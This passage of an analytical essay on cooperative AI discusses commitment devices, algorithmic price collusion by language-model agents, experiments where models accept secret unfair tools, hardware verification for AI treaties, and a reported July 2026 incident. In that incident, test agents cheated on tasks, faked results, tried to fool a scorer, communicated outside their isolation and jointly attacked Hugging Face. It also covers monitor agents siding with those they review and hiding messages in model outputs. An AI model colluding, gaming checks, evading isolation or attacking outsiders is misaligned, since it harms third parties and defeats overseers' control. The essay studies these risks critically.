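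Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation. Repeated play became much less effective when partners varied, a drawback for agents that will often deal with strangers. Cooperation also increased when Tewolde and colleagues simulated pressure to adopt the most profitable strategies, so it did not depend on the models being generous. But none of the four mechanisms lets one agent alone bind itself to a demand, so the experiment did not compare multilateral devices with unilateral ones.

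Wyse and colleagues had agents write their own contracts. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each move, and each starts without one of the colours it may need. They can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but without a contract nothing makes them keep those promises. In one version of the contract, the agents negotiate which squares each will supply chips for, a separate language model turns the deal into a structured record, and the game transfers the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stays in ordinary language and the separate model decides at each turn whether it applies. Contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading, but the agents did poorly on boards where only one of them needed help.

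Those boards illustrate a limit of consent, which protects a party only against doing worse than it would without a contract. If an agent can first bind itself to sign nothing that gives it less than 9, its counterpart will consent to a contract that gives the agent 9 and the counterpart 1. The suggestion by Dafoe and colleagues is therefore sound only where agents cannot easily bind themselves to such demands beforehand. Consent also does not protect people outside the contract, such as the customers of two firms that agree on a price.

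The line between unilateral and multilateral commitments is also not sharp. Dafoe and colleagues mention a compact between US states, in which each member pledges its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same pledge. Each pledge is unilateral and conditional, but together they work like a multilateral agreement. A rule against unilateral commitments would forbid useful pledges like these.

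Multilateral devices probably leave more room for outside funding than unilateral ones. An agent's owner can profit from a unilateral commitment and so has a reason to pay for it. A contract system needs a common standard and an enforcer that both sides trust, and it benefits everyone who uses it, as the shared seismic network does.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

Even agents that want to cooperate and can bind themselves have to agree on terms. An equal split is the obvious answer when the two sides are in the same position, but often they are not. Suppose plan A gives the first agent 8 and the second 3, plan B gives each 5, and both get nothing unless they choose the same plan. An agent that wants the largest total prefers plan A, while one that wants the worse-off party to do as well as possible prefers plan B. Both principles are impartial, but if the agents follow different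 ones and neither gives way, they get nothing.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) found such failures in agents trained to cooperate. One of their training methods gives an agent a principle of fairness and makes it punish a partner that departs from that principle. They used it in a game where two players must work together to collect some of the coins, and one player gains more from these coins than the other. A principle that values equality allows the disadvantaged player to take an extra coin for itself now and then. An agent trained to maximise the players' total gain may treat this as cheating and retaliate.

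The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs in full, so better information would not have helped. Agents that could switch between principles, however, cooperated significantly more.

But flexibility can be exploited. In the example with two plans, a flexible second agent accepts plan A whenever the first agent will consider nothing else. The first agent's principal therefore gains by sending a rigid agent. If the second agent's principal reasons the same way, the rigid agents meet and both get nothing. An agent that cannot revise its idea of fairness is in effect committed to a demand, even if nobody meant it as a threat. Stastny and colleagues conclude that even adaptable agents face a fundamental trade-off between avoiding exploitation and cooperating reliably.

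Program equilibrium has the same weakness, because the principals have to agree on a text before the programs can enforce it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each principal could submit a text that gives its own side 4.2 and the other side 1.2. The two texts would differ, so both programs would defect and each side would get 1.

The recent experiments with language models hardly test this problem. Wyse and colleagues paired each model with a copy of itself, and two copies probably apply similar standards of fairness. Tewolde and colleagues paired different models, but in games where one cooperative outcome stands out. A harder test would pair agents from different companies, negotiating for principals who disagree about what is fair.

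## Pricing agents and the July 2026 incident: cooperation at others' expense

Agents can collude, which means cooperating in a way that harms those outside the group. If the only two bakeries in a town let agents set their prices, for example, and the agents stop undercutting each other, both owners earn more and their customers pay more for bread. Dafoe and colleagues expect the participants' gains to outweigh such harm in many cases. Experiments with pricing agents offer a way to check this.

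### Two sellers and two benchmarks

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would keep prices high without anyone asking them to. They simulated a market in which two firms had the same costs and sold similar products, and had a separate GPT-4-based agent set each firm's prices. Each run lasted 300 periods. In each period, both agents set a price, then saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. The agents did not know how demand depended on price or that the competitor was also a machine, and they could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise their firm's long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

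Two benchmarks show how far the agents departed from competition. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of both firms would choose. If each unit costs 1 to make, the demand formula in the experiment gives these values:

| | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.92 |
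| Units sold by each firm | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| Joint profit of the two firms | 44.6 | 67.5 |
| Consumers' gain from buying | 71.5 | 32.7 |

(The last row is the value of the products to buyers minus what they pay. The numbers are a calculation from the formula, not results of the experiment.)

When the colluding firms move from the competitive to the monopoly price, they gain 22.9 and consumers lose 38.8. In this market, consumers, who are outside the collusion, therefore lose about 1.7 for every 1 that the firms gain.

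Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the agents' instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeatedly told the agent to do nothing to undermine profitability. The second told it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and encouraged some risky or aggressive experiments. Average prices over the last 50 periods were above the competitive benchmark with both versions, but substantially higher with the first. Under the first version, they were sometimes even above the monopoly price, and joint profits came close to the highest possible. When asked, the agents given this version also answered that undercutting raises sales, so the difference seems to have come from what the instructions emphasised.

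A shopkeeper could write either version in good faith. Asking the model for reassurance would not help much, because when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was a firm no.

### Why neither agent cuts its price

If the competitor charges the monopoly price, a firm can raise its profit from about 34 to about 41 for one period by cutting its own price to 1.66. But if the competitor responds by returning to the competitive price permanently, the firm earns only about 22 in every later period. The cut is therefore a mistake for any firm that values a payoff in the next period at more than about two fifths of the same payoff now.

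In the agents' notes to themselves, Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected prices, they rewound the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change. The agents also tended to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods.

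The same mechanism supports an arms agreement in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each pricing agent saw every price, so any price cut was certain to be detected. The two firms' agents could monitor each other through the price record, much as the parties to a test ban use a seismic network, but consumers would have been better off without that record. The high prices also depended on the agents themselves, which read the record, worked out what the competitor would do and kept the price up without a decision by their owners.

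### From GPT-4 to newer models and real markets

The first results date from the winter of 2023–24. In a revision of August 2026, Fish and colleagues report that they still hold with GPT-5.2, despite its much stronger reasoning, and when the two firms use different pricing algorithms. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a related result in which agents choosing how much of several goods their firms would produce divided the market between them.

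Companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, as recent adopters. They also cite evidence that firms with AI pricing have increased their mark-ups faster than others. Collusion could explain this, but so could algorithms that better estimate what customers will pay. The experimental market is also much simpler than a real one. For example, new firms cannot enter it to take advantage of the high prices.

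It is unclear how much cooperative skill the agents needed. Fish and colleagues cite a study of human managers in which those with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while the others overestimated what they would gain by undercutting. More capable agents might therefore be worse for customers. But GPT-4 already reached these prices without messages or contracts, so withholding research on communication or commitment would not have prevented those prices.

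### Offers of a secret advantage

The pricing experiments show what outcomes agents reach, but not whether agents would knowingly join a scheme against others. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested this directly. Four agents played either a card game of bluffing and challenges or a game in which they competed for apples but had to keep a shared river clean. The researchers offered one agent either a private channel to a partner or private strategy hints for the two of them. In the standard offer, they told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse, and the tool became available only if the chosen partner also accepted.

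Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The acceptance rates depended heavily on the wording, as these six models show (the first figure in each cell is for the channel, the second for the hints):

| Model | Offer called secret and unfair | Neutral wording | Offer with an ethical warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 81% / 83% |
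| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 3% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% / 98% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% / 0% | 58% / 90% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 49% | 0% / 0% |

Only the last two models refused the standard offer, and both often accepted the same tools under the neutral wording, which didn't mention unfairness or use adversarial language. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. When the offer left out only the statement that the tool was unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused both tools, and Qwen2.5-72B still refused the channel but accepted the hints 86 percent of the time. A refusal may depend more on how the whole offer is described than on the advantage itself. The agents' objective also affected some models' choices. Without the instruction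 to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14 percent of the time, down from 100 percent, but it still always accepted the channel.

One unwilling partner was often enough to prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the hints, and Claude refused every invitation, so only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's invitations led to an active alliance.

Where alliances did form, the other players lost out. In the card game, partners with a private channel challenged other players' claims 31 percent of the time, down from 98 percent, because they had agreed not to challenge each other. Their average score rose from about 10 to about 32 points per game. In the river game, the scores of the players outside the alliance almost stopped growing. These games used only small models, so they provide little evidence of how well stronger ones would collude.

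Accepting an advantage in a bluffing game is also weaker evidence of bad intent than accepting one in a market. The standard offer came from the game's designer, so a model might reasonably have taken it as part of the rules. When Zeng and Rudzicz left the designer out of the offer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate for the channel fell to 52 percent and a small Qwen model's fell to zero. The other models that had accepted the channel still almost always did.

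### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents cooperated against outsiders, though nobody had offered them a way to cooperate. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Afterwards it let researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine the records.

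METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to communicate, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were a small fraction of all the agents OpenAI had launched, but many of the others may never have found the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part, some perhaps only briefly.

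Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They had found a way to get the expected answers by cheating, but believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. Much of the activity on the board was an effort to fool this scorer. METR concludes that the attack grew out of that effort, and that the agents seemed to want information about the scorer more than the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to a search for solutions, but agrees that worry about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the answer. This extra effort gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they feared.

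The investigators inferred these motives from the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". The same explanation appears in many separate records, which makes it fairly credible, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. METR also had no access to the research model and did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. In about 7 percent of the records, agents had faked some of the results of their own actions, though the cases METR found were small tests. Most of the leading agents stopped abruptly on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish, so nobody knows what they would have done with more time.

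### Skill, goals and isolation

The incident had several causes. The agents showed cooperative skill by dividing the work, assigning tasks to one another and developing signals for pausing a risky step. METR thinks the group reached some results that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But agents also got in each other's way, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped.

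The agents used this skill to pursue a faulty goal. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

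The agents were also poorly isolated. They shared a service that they could misuse to communicate and reach the internet. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. The test also ran without the protections that OpenAI gives its public products. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's usual set-up made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

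Each cause made the others worse. If the agents had been unable to communicate, they would mostly have stayed stuck on separate tasks. With a sound goal, they would have had no reason to attack anyone, and with proper isolation they could not have reached Hugging Face.

OpenAI trains some agents to work together on shared tasks, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training. METR did not test that explanation. If it is right, teaching agents to cooperate when allowed also made them more likely to cooperate without permission. The case also suggests that a funder's money would add little to this kind of skill, because OpenAI was already training it for its own purposes.

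A stronger inclination to cooperate would not have prevented the attack either. The agents were helpful to each other and sometimes self-sacrificing, but many lacked judgement about whom to help and with what. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated because the target was outside its task, but went ahead after another agent posted permission and a six-minute deadline.

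The pricing agents did what their principals had asked, and consumers paid higher prices as a result, whereas the agents on the message board also broke into the systems of the company that ran them. Making agents more faithful to their principals would help prevent break-ins like that, but it would not help consumers and might make an agent better at keeping prices high.

### Observers that can take sides

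AI systems that monitor other AI systems might collude to hide what they detect. Seismometers can't collude to hide an explosion, and they have no stake in the treaty they help verify.

METR ran into this problem during its own investigation. The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR relied on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR found no evidence that its analysis agents had lied, but could not rule this out. It also worried that reading about so much collusion might have made them more inclined to collude.

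A badly calibrated seismometer also gives wrong readings, but its errors don't depend on sympathy with the state it monitors, so engineers can find them by testing it on known explosions. A bias that may appear only when one agent reads another's reasons is harder to test for.

### Law and competition

A defender of cooperative capabilities can reply that people collude too. Governments punish cartels and competitors undercut them, but nobody concludes from price-fixing that managers should not learn to negotiate.

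The reply is right that the law applies to companies that use agents. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But investigators usually look for evidence of an agreement, such as messages between competitors, and often rely on a cartel member who confesses in return for leniency. Two agents that respond only to each other's prices leave no such messages, and their owners may have nothing to confess. Fish and colleagues cite a warning by the economist Klein that existing enforcement is least suited to this form of collusion.

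Competition restrains collusion less when sellers can change prices quickly. In a textbook model, *n* sellers of an identical product share the monopoly profit equally. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period, after which the price falls to cost. Collusion lasts only if a dollar of profit next period is worth at least 1 − 1/*n* dollars now, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. Suppose that sellers discount the future by 15 percent a year. If they change prices once a year, a dollar next period is worth 0.87 now, too little to sustain collusion among ten sellers. If their agents change prices every day, it is worth more than 0.999, so ten sellers can keep the price high. Ten agents might still fail to settle on the same high price without talking to each other, and newcomers might undercut them all.

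### Treaties at others' expense

Arms control can also be a bargain among powerful states that disadvantages others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. A test ban favours states that have already learned what they need from their tests. Anyone who regards verification of such treaties as a good precedent cannot reject cooperative agents merely because some cooperation harms outsiders.

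This objection shows that the value of a seismometer depends on the treaty it serves. But states without nuclear weapons could choose whether to join these treaties, and many of them benefit because their neighbours are bound too. The CTBTO also sends its data to every signatory, so weaker states can check on stronger ones. The consumers in the pricing experiment had no say in the price and no way of knowing that the agents had stopped competing. Governments have to negotiate an unfair treaty before a seismometer can help enforce it, whereas two pricing agents can reach an unfair arrangement by themselves, and even their owners may not notice.

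## Hardware attestation and trust services: verification tools applied to AI

States use seismometers and inspectors to check each other from the outside, whereas theory of mind is a skill inside an AI agent. Sensors may therefore look safer either because states use them or because they are outside the party they check. Verification tools for AI help to separate these explanations, since they resemble sensors but apply to AI. Some would let governments check each other's AI development, and others would let agents from different companies check each other.

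### Checking a declared training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and the largest runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Daley describes a demanding test case in which the United States and China must declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation and carry it out under monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of checking into four claims: the declared work happened as described, it complied with the rules, the known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and there are no hidden data centres.

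Suppose an operator declares a run on 10,000 chips for 90 days. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the total:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly as many as Nvidia's H100, and the operator uses 40 percent of that capacity, the run takes about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A verifier could check the declaration in four steps.

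1. Chip inventory. The operator lists its chips, and inspectors compare the list with sales records and a random sample of the chips in the building. A chip can also hold a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages and so identify itself.

2. Signed logs. During the run, the chips record which code and data they use. To keep these secret, they release only hashes, short strings calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A signed statement about what software a device is running is called an attestation. It relies on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software.

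3. Comparison and partial recomputation. The operator saves the state of the model at intervals. The verifier picks some intervals at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the work and compares the results. If the operator faked 5 percent of the intervals, 20 checks would find a fake 64 percent of the time and 60 checks 95 percent. Power meters also help to show whether the chips did more work than the operator declared.

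4. Request for access. Suppose the chips used far more electricity than the declared run can explain. Baker and colleagues list responses in order of severity, from a request for clarification and a focused investigation to a temporary pause of the cluster and partial penalties. In Daley's test case, a jointly governed secretariat would ask for managed access, meaning a visit under agreed limits.

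| Part of the check | What it can show | What it assumes | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The listed chips exist and are in the declared place | There is no large stock elsewhere | Inspectors could start at once if admitted |
| Signed logs | Chips with known keys ran the declared code | Nobody copied a key or altered a chip | Some AI chips have the basic features, but a capable state might defeat them |
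| Recomputation | Sampled parts of the run give the declared results | The operator did not design data to fool the test | Small pilots |
| Power and network monitoring | Large undeclared work is unlikely | Sensors are intact and cover every connection | Designs and early pilots |
| Managed access | Inspectors can investigate a particular conflict | The host admits them while evidence remains | Familiar from arms control, but needs an agreement |

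In the 2025 Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. They made this judgement under some pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will learn to spread training efficiently over many small sites.

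### Chips, cables and hidden sites

A verifier who relies on signed logs has to trust the chip that signs them. Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect an advanced chip completely without destroying it, and finding no problem in one chip doesn't prove that the next is secure. If a design turns out to be insecure, replacing the chips is expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

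Separate devices avoid part of this problem because engineers can add them to existing data centres and keep them simple enough for both sides to examine. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months to develop, compared with several years for new features inside chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier can later pick some of them and have a secure facility examine the original data without revealing it. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that nothing else leaves by that route, an assurance Iraq lacked about the equipment that relayed UNSCOM's camera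 pictures.

Nobody has yet validated the complete device on real hardware, and it has a serious gap. An operator could hide messages in a model's ordinary answers, because small rounding differences between computations make several slightly different answers plausible. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, an operator could use a cluster of 200,000 chips to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes recording enough detail to repeat each computation exactly, so that rounding differences could no longer hide a message. Both papers deal mainly with inference, the use of a finished model, and verifying training would need further work.

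Practical tests have begun. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a pilot of network monitoring and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies would benefit from more spending on verification, so the published failures will be more informative than the companies' own descriptions.

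Hidden data centres may be harder to deal with than dishonest logs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually detect a site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but a site with 100 fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. If a state actively hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

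How much this matters depends on the limit in the treaty. The four fixed-limit proposals they compare would cap training runs at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 hidden H100s would pass the lowest limit in three days but would need about eight years to pass the highest. With 100,000 chips, passing the highest would take less than ten months. A high limit is easier to verify, but it may not stay safe for long, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous capability.

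### Identity, reputation and trusted observations

A company whose agent deals with a stranger's agent has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The company may not know who owns the other agent, which model it runs or whether it kept its earlier promises.

An identity record can link an agent to its owner through a private key that signs the agent's messages. The signature shows that someone with the key approved a message, but not which model wrote it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, note that paying customers of a cloud service have no guarantee that the intended model produced an answer. A full cryptographic proof can take hundreds of seconds per query. Their protocol requires less computation: the provider commits to a record of the model's internal calculations and then reveals a few entries along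 randomly chosen paths.

A reputation system attaches the results of past deals to an identity, so it works only if the identity is costly to replace. If an agent could gain £400 by cheating but would lose a good record worth £2,000 in future business, it should not cheat. But if its owner can register a new agent for £50 and get equally good terms, the old record is worth only £50, and cheating brings a net gain of £350. Wyse and colleagues pointed out this weakness. A registry that recorded deals against the owner would remove much of it, although the registry's operator could then threaten a small business with a bad rating.

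Hardware can also verify observations. For example, a sealed warehouse scale could sign its readings, so a buyer's agent would not have to take the seller's word for the weight of a strawberry delivery. The signature would show that the reading came from the scale, but not that the crates contained strawberries.

### Two purchasing agents and a mediator

Suppose two clinics need disposable gloves. A supplier charges £10 a box, or £8 if the combined order reaches 1,000 boxes. Clinic A needs 600 boxes and clinic B needs 500. Neither wants the other to know its quantity, which might reveal how many patients it has. They would pay £11,000 in total if they ordered separately and £8,800 if they ordered together.

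Their purchasing agents could use a short program on a third party's computer as a mediator. The computer uses confidential computing, a hardware feature designed to hide data even from whoever operates the machine. Harack and colleagues explain that this feature lets two parties review a program in advance, run it on data that each keeps hidden from the other, and see only the results.

Both agents read the program, check an attestation that the computer is running it, and submit encrypted quantities. The program adds them up and reveals only whether the total reaches 1,000. If it does, the program sends the two orders to the supplier, which invoices each clinic separately. Each clinic's manager has until 5 p.m. to cancel.

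| Party | What it learns | What it can overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | B needs at least 400 boxes | Its manager can cancel before 5 p.m. |
| Clinic B | A needs at least 500 boxes | Its manager can cancel before 5 p.m. |
| Supplier | Both quantities | It can refuse the order |
| Computer's operator | The two clinics used the mediator | It can switch the computer off, but not alter the result unnoticed |

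Neither agent can overrule the result on its own, and after the deadline the order binds both clinics. Everything in the table depends on the hardware being secure.

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something. If A's agent could repeat the calculation with different quantities, each answer would halve the range of possible values for B, and the agent could find any number up to 1,000 in ten attempts. The program should therefore accept only one quantity from each clinic per order. An agent could also submit a false quantity to learn about the other clinic, then have its manager cancel. A cancellation fee would discourage this, but it would also penalise a manager who had caught a mistake.

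This mediator only has to add two numbers. If the clinics asked a language model to weigh price against urgency and quality, they could still confirm which model ran, but they could not tell from its code what it would recommend. To check the recommendation, they might need the records the mediator was supposed to hide. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which an employer wants to check an AI system's assessment of whether an employee is fit for work without seeing the medical records behind it. Ideally the check would be fast and private, but the paper cites earlier results that limit fast checking even when privacy isn't required.

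### When an external tool binds its user

Trust services can also help people coerce or collude. Two sellers could give a mediator their costs and receive a common price, each confident that the other had not learned its costs. Attestation could also strengthen a threat. In the bargain over 10, an agent that demands 9 succeeds only if its counterpart believes the agent cannot back down. A signed statement that the agent is running a program nobody can change would give the counterpart good reason to believe this.

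So even a tool outside the agent can be dual-use, serving both cooperation and coercion. Keeping it outside the agent still helps, because people can examine the tool, limit what it reveals and switch it off. But unlike a seismometer's reading, an attested commitment binds its user.

The same difference appears in proposals for governments. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) favour flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A secure processor attached to an AI chip would monitor the chip's data and block computations that break an agreed rule. Unlike a sensor, it could stop a dangerous run before it finished. But whoever controlled the rules could also disable a rival's computers. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require several authorised parties to approve any change to the rules, and Baker and colleagues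 suggest similar approval for enforcement. An external tool that acts by itself thus raises some of the same problems as an agent, so the important distinction is not between states and AI, or simply between external tools and built-in skills.

### The same program in a new situation

Attestation can show which program ran, but knowing which language model ran is little help in predicting what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. In Zeng and Rudzicz's games, a change of wording switched Claude Sonnet 4.5 from always refusing a private channel to always accepting it, though an attestation of the model would have been identical in both cases.

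An agent's owner can also change its instructions, memory or tools between checks without changing the model. Harack and colleagues describe liveness pings, coded queries that a device has to answer every few seconds. These make it difficult to modify the hardware unnoticed, but they would not reveal a copy of the agent on another computer and might not reveal a change to the agent's instructions.

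Checks on training have a related weakness. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a violator who does forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then uses the results in a larger, monitored run. The monitored run could have accurate logs and be within the size limit. One remedy in the paper is for inspectors to review all the training code for new methods, but this would reveal far more than a count of operations. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by using more computation when they answer questions, without a new training run, so he regards a limit on training as a warning indicator rather than a limit on capability.

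### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Compliance records can leak secrets even if nobody sees the model. Daley's example is a series of signed totals, which might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could combine such records with satellite images, hiring data and scientific publications, and keep them for more capable AI systems to analyze later.

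Daley argues that the trade-off between transparency and security can be self-reinforcing. A state that fears leaks shares less data, which increases doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other state use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first state more afraid of leaks. AI can help detect violations, but it can also help a rival learn more from the same data, so stronger monitoring may make agreement harder to reach.

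Whether it does depends on the size of the two effects. In the invented example of weapons inspections, a deal saved a state 4, and at the transparency its rival required, 0.7, the less leaky tool reduced the state's security by 2.45. If better analysis doubles what the rival can infer, the security loss rises to 4.9, which is more than the deal saves, so the deal fails. But better analysis may also let the rival manage with less access. At a transparency of 0.6, the loss would be 3.6, so the deal would still be worthwhile, but by a smaller margin. The state would be better off than before only if the required transparency fell below about 0.5. Daley gives plausible reasons to expect more leakage, but doesn't measure either effect.

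He proposes three remedies, which he expects to slow the cycle without ending it. Under the first, filterability, designers should separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. Designers should also test how much leaks when someone repeats queries or combines the answers with other data, as in the example of the two clinics. The splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' design is a step in this direction, but it cannot limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

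Another remedy is to test doubts about an agreement as rigorously as the technology is tested. Experts would agree in advance which forms of cheating to consider, disclose who pays them, have others repeat their work and state how uncertain the results are. If the methods were too sensitive to publish, a panel that both sides trusted could release the conclusions. Opponents would then find it harder to present every imaginable form of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

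Daley also recommends joint testing, like that done by the Group of Scientific Experts for the nuclear test ban, before governments settle into fixed positions. That group took two decades, so he wants much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. The tests should measure speed as well as accuracy, because evidence that arrives after a developer has trained and copied a prohibited model is too late to serve as a warning.

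### Arms control for a general-purpose technology

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States. They argue that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can prepare legal documents, write fraudulent emails or help design proteins, and an inspector would find the same equipment in each case. (They disclose that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the essay that contains this argument.) They also expect China to cheat while American law holds American companies to the rules. Instead of arms control, they would prefer to deny rivals access to chips, manufacturing equipment and expertise.

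The objection is persuasive against rules on what people do with a finished model. Harack and colleagues also expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to be only partly verifiable, even after five years of work. The objection is weaker against a limit on the size of training runs, because inspectors can estimate how much computation chips performed without knowing what the model is for. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos, which satellites can easily identify, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster is large and visible, but it may serve commercial and military users at the same time.

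Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on knowing where chips go. They cite Singapore's February 2025 fraud charges against three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. These are good reasons to doubt export controls as well as a treaty that relies on a chip inventory, and better tracking would help with both.

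Their political argument is harder to answer with technology, because verification can expose cheating but cannot make a government want restraint. Daley also accepts this, and notes that a state has little incentive to agree to monitoring if it expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance.

### Paying for assurance before a treaty exists

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue for investing in assurance technology early so that governments have more options if they later want a deal. AI gives them less time to prepare than nuclear weapons did. Nuclear inspectors can schedule visits based on how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb, but nobody can reliably predict how soon an AI developer will reach a dangerous capability. Computation also leaves no physical trace comparable to enriched uranium, so monitoring equipment may have to be in place before a violation begins.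 Ammann helped write the flexHEG proposal and so has a stake in one of the technologies, but the argument for early work does not depend on that design.

A treaty may never exist, but that is a weaker objection to cheap experiments than to a worldwide installation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration of their device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The test would be useful even if it failed, because it would show governments which promises they cannot yet verify. Replacing millions of chips would be a much larger risk, and hard to justify before the designs have withstood serious attacks.

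Companies already supply some of the technology for their own reasons. Nvidia sells chips with confidential computing, which cloud customers can use to protect their data, so a general subsidy for it might change little. But Harack and colleagues note that the version on Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100, is not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which a rival state might well attempt. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies are very difficult to persuade to give up performance for security. Public money would probably add most where there is no ordinary customer: monitoring devices that both rivals can take apart, a neutral data centre that they secure together, and independent teams paid to try to defeat the security of both.

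## The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding policy

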